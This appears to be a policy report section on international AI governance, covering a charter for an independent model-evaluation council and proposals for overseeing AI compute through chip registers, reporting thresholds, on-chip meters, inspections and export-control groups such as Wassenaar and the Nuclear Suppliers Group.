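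1. Appointments. The Council has nine members, who each serve a single term of six years. A committee of scientists nominates them, and the founders elect them by a two-thirds majority. Members may not work for a government or a developer during their term or for two years afterwards. The founders may remove a member only after three independent judges have found serious misconduct. The members choose the director.
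2. Levy. Each founder pays a fixed share of the budget, in proportion to its national income and three years in advance. No founder may attach conditions to its payment.
3. Staff. The Council employs its own staff on contracts of at least five years. Governments and firms may lend it specialists for up to a tenth of its posts. These specialists may not evaluate models from their own employer or country.
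4. Publication. The Council publishes each evaluation within 60 days of completing it. The developer has the first 21 days to point out errors and any details that would help an attacker. The Council alone decides what to omit, and it marks each omission.
5. Mandate. The Council continues until three-quarters of the founders vote to end it, which they may do only after an outside review. It closes two years after the vote. Changing any of these five clauses takes the same majority.

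The founders could adopt the first and last clauses without a treaty, because these mainly limit what the founders may do. If the charter were non-binding, a government that broke them would face only political consequences. Incorporating the Council as a Swiss association would help, because Swiss law lets a member ask a court to overturn a decision that violates the association's rules. A founder could therefore sue if the others improperly dismissed an evaluator. But Swiss law also lets any member resign, so no charter could stop a government from leaving.

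The founders only partly control the levy. Ministers can promise money, but parliaments vote on it each year, so the Council's financial security would come mainly from payment in advance. If the Council cost €40 million a year, it would start with a reserve of €120 million. If founders who supplied a quarter of the budget then left, the reserve would cover the yearly gap of €10 million for twelve years. Even if everyone stopped paying, the evaluators could work for three more years. A levy on developers would spread the cost more fairly, but only national legislatures can impose one.

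The Council could sign staff contracts as soon as it was incorporated. The host country's employment law would govern those contracts, and staff would have immunity only if the host granted it. The founders could promise not to put pressure on their own nationals, but an official who suffered for an unwelcome finding would have no international tribunal to appeal to.

Publication is harder still. The founders can give up their own veto, and if some refuse, they could copy the OECD's anti-bribery body, whose country assessments need the consent of all members but one. But they cannot override a developer's trade-secret protection or an export-control order that forbids sharing technical details. A developer might also sue, and a council without immunity would have to defend itself in court.

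The Council's charter cannot give it access to models, so it would have to obtain access by contract. Incorporation helps because a contract between a developer and an association binds both without a treaty. The developer could agree to submit every new frontier model for five years, accept the publication clause and leave a large deposit that it would forfeit if it refused to comply. This would be firmer than the non-binding memoranda the American institute has relied on. The companies that signed the Paris Call would be the obvious ones to ask first.

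The founders could put more pressure on developers by requiring an evaluation before a model can be sold in their countries, as Macron suggested. Neither the contract nor the sales rule would protect the Council from an American order like the one that shut out Britain's institute. Under such an order, the developer would accept the loss of its deposit. Only an agreement that included the United States could provide that protection. Until then, the Council could count on testing models from developers in its founders' own countries, such as Cohere in Canada, and any model that its owner had released for download.

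## Proposals for international oversight of AI computing power

Several proposals would supervise computing power, or compute, because a developer that refuses to show an evaluator its frontier model still needs thousands of specialised chips to train it, and somebody has to make, ship, house and power those chips. Ansari (2026) gives the usual reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A large training run, the computation that produces a model, takes a big building and a lot of electricity, so outsiders may notice it. Governments can stop chips at a border. Regulators can also count chips and the operations they perform, whereas there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is.

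Very few firms make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with the nuclear trade, in which between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the main dual-use goods. Belfield also cites an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a most-advanced AI chip, so an oversight body could leave ordinary computers alone.

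A chip count can show which organisations are able to train a frontier model, and a government can then ask those organisations what they are doing. It can't replace evaluation, because it doesn't show what a model can do.

### Four tasks and the law behind them

Supervising compute involves at least four tasks, and a body without a treaty could do part of each:

| Task | What the body could do by itself | What needs national law or consent | Readiness, according to Ansari |
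|---|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Keep the register and take reports from willing firms | Compulsory reports of every sale and resale | Near-term |
| Reporting large training runs | Write a common form and compare the answers | A duty to report, with penalties | Usable now |
| Metering on the chip | Publish a technical standard | A rule that chipmakers must build the meter in | Needs research |
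| Inspecting sites | Train and accredit inspectors | Entry to the site | Usable now |

A register would give each chip a number and record its owners from the factory to the scrapyard. Belfield thinks it could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A body founded by charter could sign contracts with all six. Resales are harder to track. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips also reach customers through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. Most of those resellers would have no contract with the body, so its records would become less reliable with each sale.

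The European Union has a reporting threshold of 10^25 operations. The United States also had one until January 2025, when it revoked the order that established it. Ansari points out that such rules rely on figures from developers, and that no government has an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies could provide a partial check, because their billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but a customer could split the work among providers. The training run for BLOOM, an open model, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which a developer could in theory disguise as 58 jobs of 10^22 spread over several providers. Detecting this would require combining all the providers' records. An international body would be well suited to that, but privacy and confidentiality laws would have to let the providers share the data.

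An on-chip meter would count operations, and the stronger designs would also stop the chip once it had used up a licensed allowance. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters, but they were designed for debugging and owners can access them through software, so their readings would be easy to falsify. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure meter, and that it would take another four years for enough metered chips to come into use. A charter body could write the standard, but Nvidia would have little reason to build the meter unless its largest customers or a government insisted.

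Inspection needs no new technology, but inspectors do need access. A government that licenses chip exports could help by requiring buyers to agree by contract to admit auditors. Inspectors can still be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers, while one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works. A stronger test is to have a running chip prove its identity with the cryptographic key inside it.

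The same key allows a cheaper, remote check of a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy. Researchers have tried a rough version on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of a server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which even a small international body could afford. The method can't locate chips that are switched off, and someone who took over one of the servers could fake the results. It also depends on chipmakers adding the software. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require some form of location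 check for advanced chips that leave the United States.

### What a small gap could hide

Suppose a developer wants to carry out a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about as many as an H100, but runs at 40% of that speed because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so one chip performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

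Dividing 10^26 by that number gives about 32,000 chips. If a register should contain 10 million chips but misses 5% of them, the missing 500,000 could carry out about 15 such runs at the same time.

This worst case assumes that every missing chip works, that all are as fast as an H100, and that their owners could gather them in groups of 32,000 with enough electricity and fast connections. In practice, many would be missing only because of clerical errors or would sit in small lots in ordinary companies. But a single owner with a tenth of them would still have enough for one run, and an owner willing to wait 180 days would need only 16,000 chips. If reporting is voluntary, the gaps won't be random, because owners with something to hide are the least likely to report.

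Tracing all but about 5% of the world's frontier AI chips is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that there are 20.2 million of these chips and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Working from these figures, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others and would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may know where some of those are.

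Satellites would probably find a site with 32,000 chips unless its owner tried to conceal it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on the small building that houses them. At 1,000 chips the cooling resembles that of a hotel or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The detection limit of 10,000 chips comes from a single study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. If that limit is about right, satellites might well miss a site large enough to cross the European threshold of 10^25 operations, which takes only about 3,200 chips running for 90 days at the speed assumed here.

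Random checks could detect some of the missing chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers from a register and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If 5% of the registered chips had secretly gone elsewhere, a request for 60 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one that the owner could not produce. These checks would miss chips that were never registered, so registration has to begin at the factory, where an auditor can compare the number of chips made with the number registered. This would require laws in only a few places. Chips that firms have already sold would remain the hardest to find.

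### Belfield's institutions and a treaty to halt development

Belfield proposes four institutions. National regulators would assess large training runs before they start, audit data centres and eventually decide whether a model may be released. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would align these national rules, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that the Agency had found compliant. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private project.

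The chip agreement provides the main incentive to accept supervision, because a country can't get the newest chips without it. Companies can't avoid supervision for long by stockpiling chips, which become outdated within a few years. The agreement could start without a treaty, as a common export policy among the few governments whose firms make chips and chipmaking tools. The Agency would need more than a common export policy once it began to inspect sites.

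Belfield expected all this to take years or decades and to build on existing rules. Four months after he wrote, the United States revoked its reporting order, and the network of government testers he hoped would grow into the Agency still has no permanent secretariat. American export controls on chips survived the change of government, so the Secure Chips Agreement now has a firmer base than the institutions meant to come before it.

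*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a much more drastic aim. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22, and restrict some research. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

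The lower limit greatly increases the number of organisations to watch. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 320 H100 chips for 90 days. Scher and colleagues give a price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, so 320 would cost $10 million, which many universities and mid-sized companies could raise. The 32,000 chips needed for 10^26 operations would cost $1 billion. The 16-chip rule addresses the problem of smaller runs because 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

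The United States and China would initially run the treaty's executive council, and the treaty would support their efforts to check on each other. The council would have no independence from the two governments that most need supervising, and would rely on each wanting to catch the other's violations, much as the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association relies on the opposed interests of employers and unions. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. A charter couldn't replace the treaty, because only national law can ban a training run or put inspectors permanently in a private data centre. But a register that governments set up now would save the treaty's inspectors much of the work of finding the chips.

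### Export-control groups without a treaty

For decades, governments have coordinated controls on sensitive goods through groups that no treaty created. Seven exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group, which now has 48 members, agrees lists of goods and guidelines for selling them. Each government puts these into its own law and issues its own export licences. The guidelines tell members to sell reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all their nuclear activities, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers. The group thus gives countries a commercial reason to admit a treaty body's inspectors, as Belfield wants the Secure Chips Agreement to do. However, powerful members can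 win exceptions to the guidelines. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, even though some Indian reactors remained closed to inspectors.

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, including chips. It followed a Cold War committee through which Western countries had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. According to the Arrangement's own history, its first meeting broke off in April 1996 without full agreement and resumed in July, when Bulgaria and Ukraine joined to make 33 founding members. The members agree on control lists and tell one another about some of the exports they refuse. Each member decides alone whether to license a sale, so one can legally sell what another has refused.

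| Question | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the chair? | The members, from among their governments | The members, in yearly rotation |
| Who pays? | Each member covers its own costs | The members |
| Who employs the staff? | It has no secretariat, and Japan's mission in Vienna handles its paperwork | A small secretariat in Vienna |
| Who controls information and publication? | The members | The members |
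| Who can change the mandate? | The members, by consensus | The members, by consensus |

An American official quoted by the Acronym Institute in 1996 described the Wassenaar secretariat as a hub that would pass information between governments and support their meetings. The secretariat doesn't inspect anything or judge whether a member has applied the export control lists. A register of chips would need a stronger secretariat, with the right to question the reports it receives.

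The Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule became a serious problem after Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. The European Commission has referred to reports that Russia blocked new controls on emerging technologies, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The export-control groups have still agreed to relax some rules, such as those on industrial lasers and batteries, which Russia had little reason to oppose. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, used to control machines that make DNA chains longer than 1,500 units and now controls those that make chains longer than 500. It also works by consensus and without a treaty, but Russia isn't a member. Chips are more contentious than DNA machines, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Wassenaar's membership did more to block new controls than its lack of a treaty did.

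Governments that wanted stricter chip controls adopted them without agreement from the whole Wassenaar group. The United States imposed its own in October 2022, and allies including Japan and the Netherlands later did the same. In 2025 and again in 2026, EU member states accepted commitments that the whole group had not adopted, and the Commission added the items to a separate "500 series" in the EU's list. The series first set a threshold of 6,000 for a chip's "total processing performance", which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. Since 20 November 2026 the series has also covered data-centre chips with scores as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. National authorities still issue the licences.

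A small group of producers can control chip exports without Russia's agreement. But the group would learn little about the chips that China makes and keeps at home, so it couldn't verify an agreement between China and the United States. A compute body that included both countries should not require consensus for routine work. Its charter could let the secretariat run the register without further approval and let a two-thirds majority update the list of chips. A government that objected to an update could opt out of it, which would leave a gap, but one that everyone knew about.

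### Cheaper training, secrets and the power of chipmakers

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, which makes any fixed threshold less useful over time. If the power needed halved each year, a model that took 32,000 chips today would take 4,000 in three years, too few for satellites to find reliably. Ansari adds that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically uses less than 1% of the original computing power. Start-ups have also trained fairly small models on chips spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections.

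Supervisors can lower their thresholds, and a charter is easier to amend than a treaty, but each reduction brings in more small organisations. Even without lower thresholds, a register would still cover at least the developers most likely to create a new danger, because the most capable models at any given time come from very large runs. If developers had to report training runs and not just releases, the register would also cover a well-known loophole, in which a developer trains a large model in secret and uses it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold. None of this helps once somebody can build a dangerous model with a few hundred chips, so compute oversight is probably most useful as a way to gain time.

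Firms and armed forces also have good reasons to keep inspectors away. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. Belfield proposes inspecting only the largest sites, and checking randomly chosen racks for tampering without looking at what they compute. That should satisfy most companies where the aim is only to count chips, since a serial number reveals little. It would work less well where inspectors want to know whether a run broke a limit. By Ansari's ratings, methods that could prove this without exposing the model still need years of research, and until they exist a developer has to trust the inspectors with its secrets.

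Countries that import chips object mainly to the power that oversight would give the producing countries. The most important firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and a body that decided who could buy their chips would give those governments great influence over everyone else. Remote off-switches would make this worse, because a foreign government could disable data centres that a country had already paid for. Belfield replies that American export controls already exclude some countries, which under the Secure Chips Agreement would at least know what they had to do to regain access. That is an improvement only if the producers restore access once a country has complied. The founders could make this promise more believable by giving importing countries half the votes on who has complied, and by leaving off-switches out of the first charter.

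Taiwan's status gives founders a practical reason to prefer a charter to a treaty. TSMC's factories are the best place to start a register, but Taiwan would have difficulty joining most treaties because it isn't a member of the United Nations and few governments recognise it as a state. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, which has no treaty, admitted it as Chinese Taipei. China is also a member of that group, though it might not accept the same arrangement for chips.
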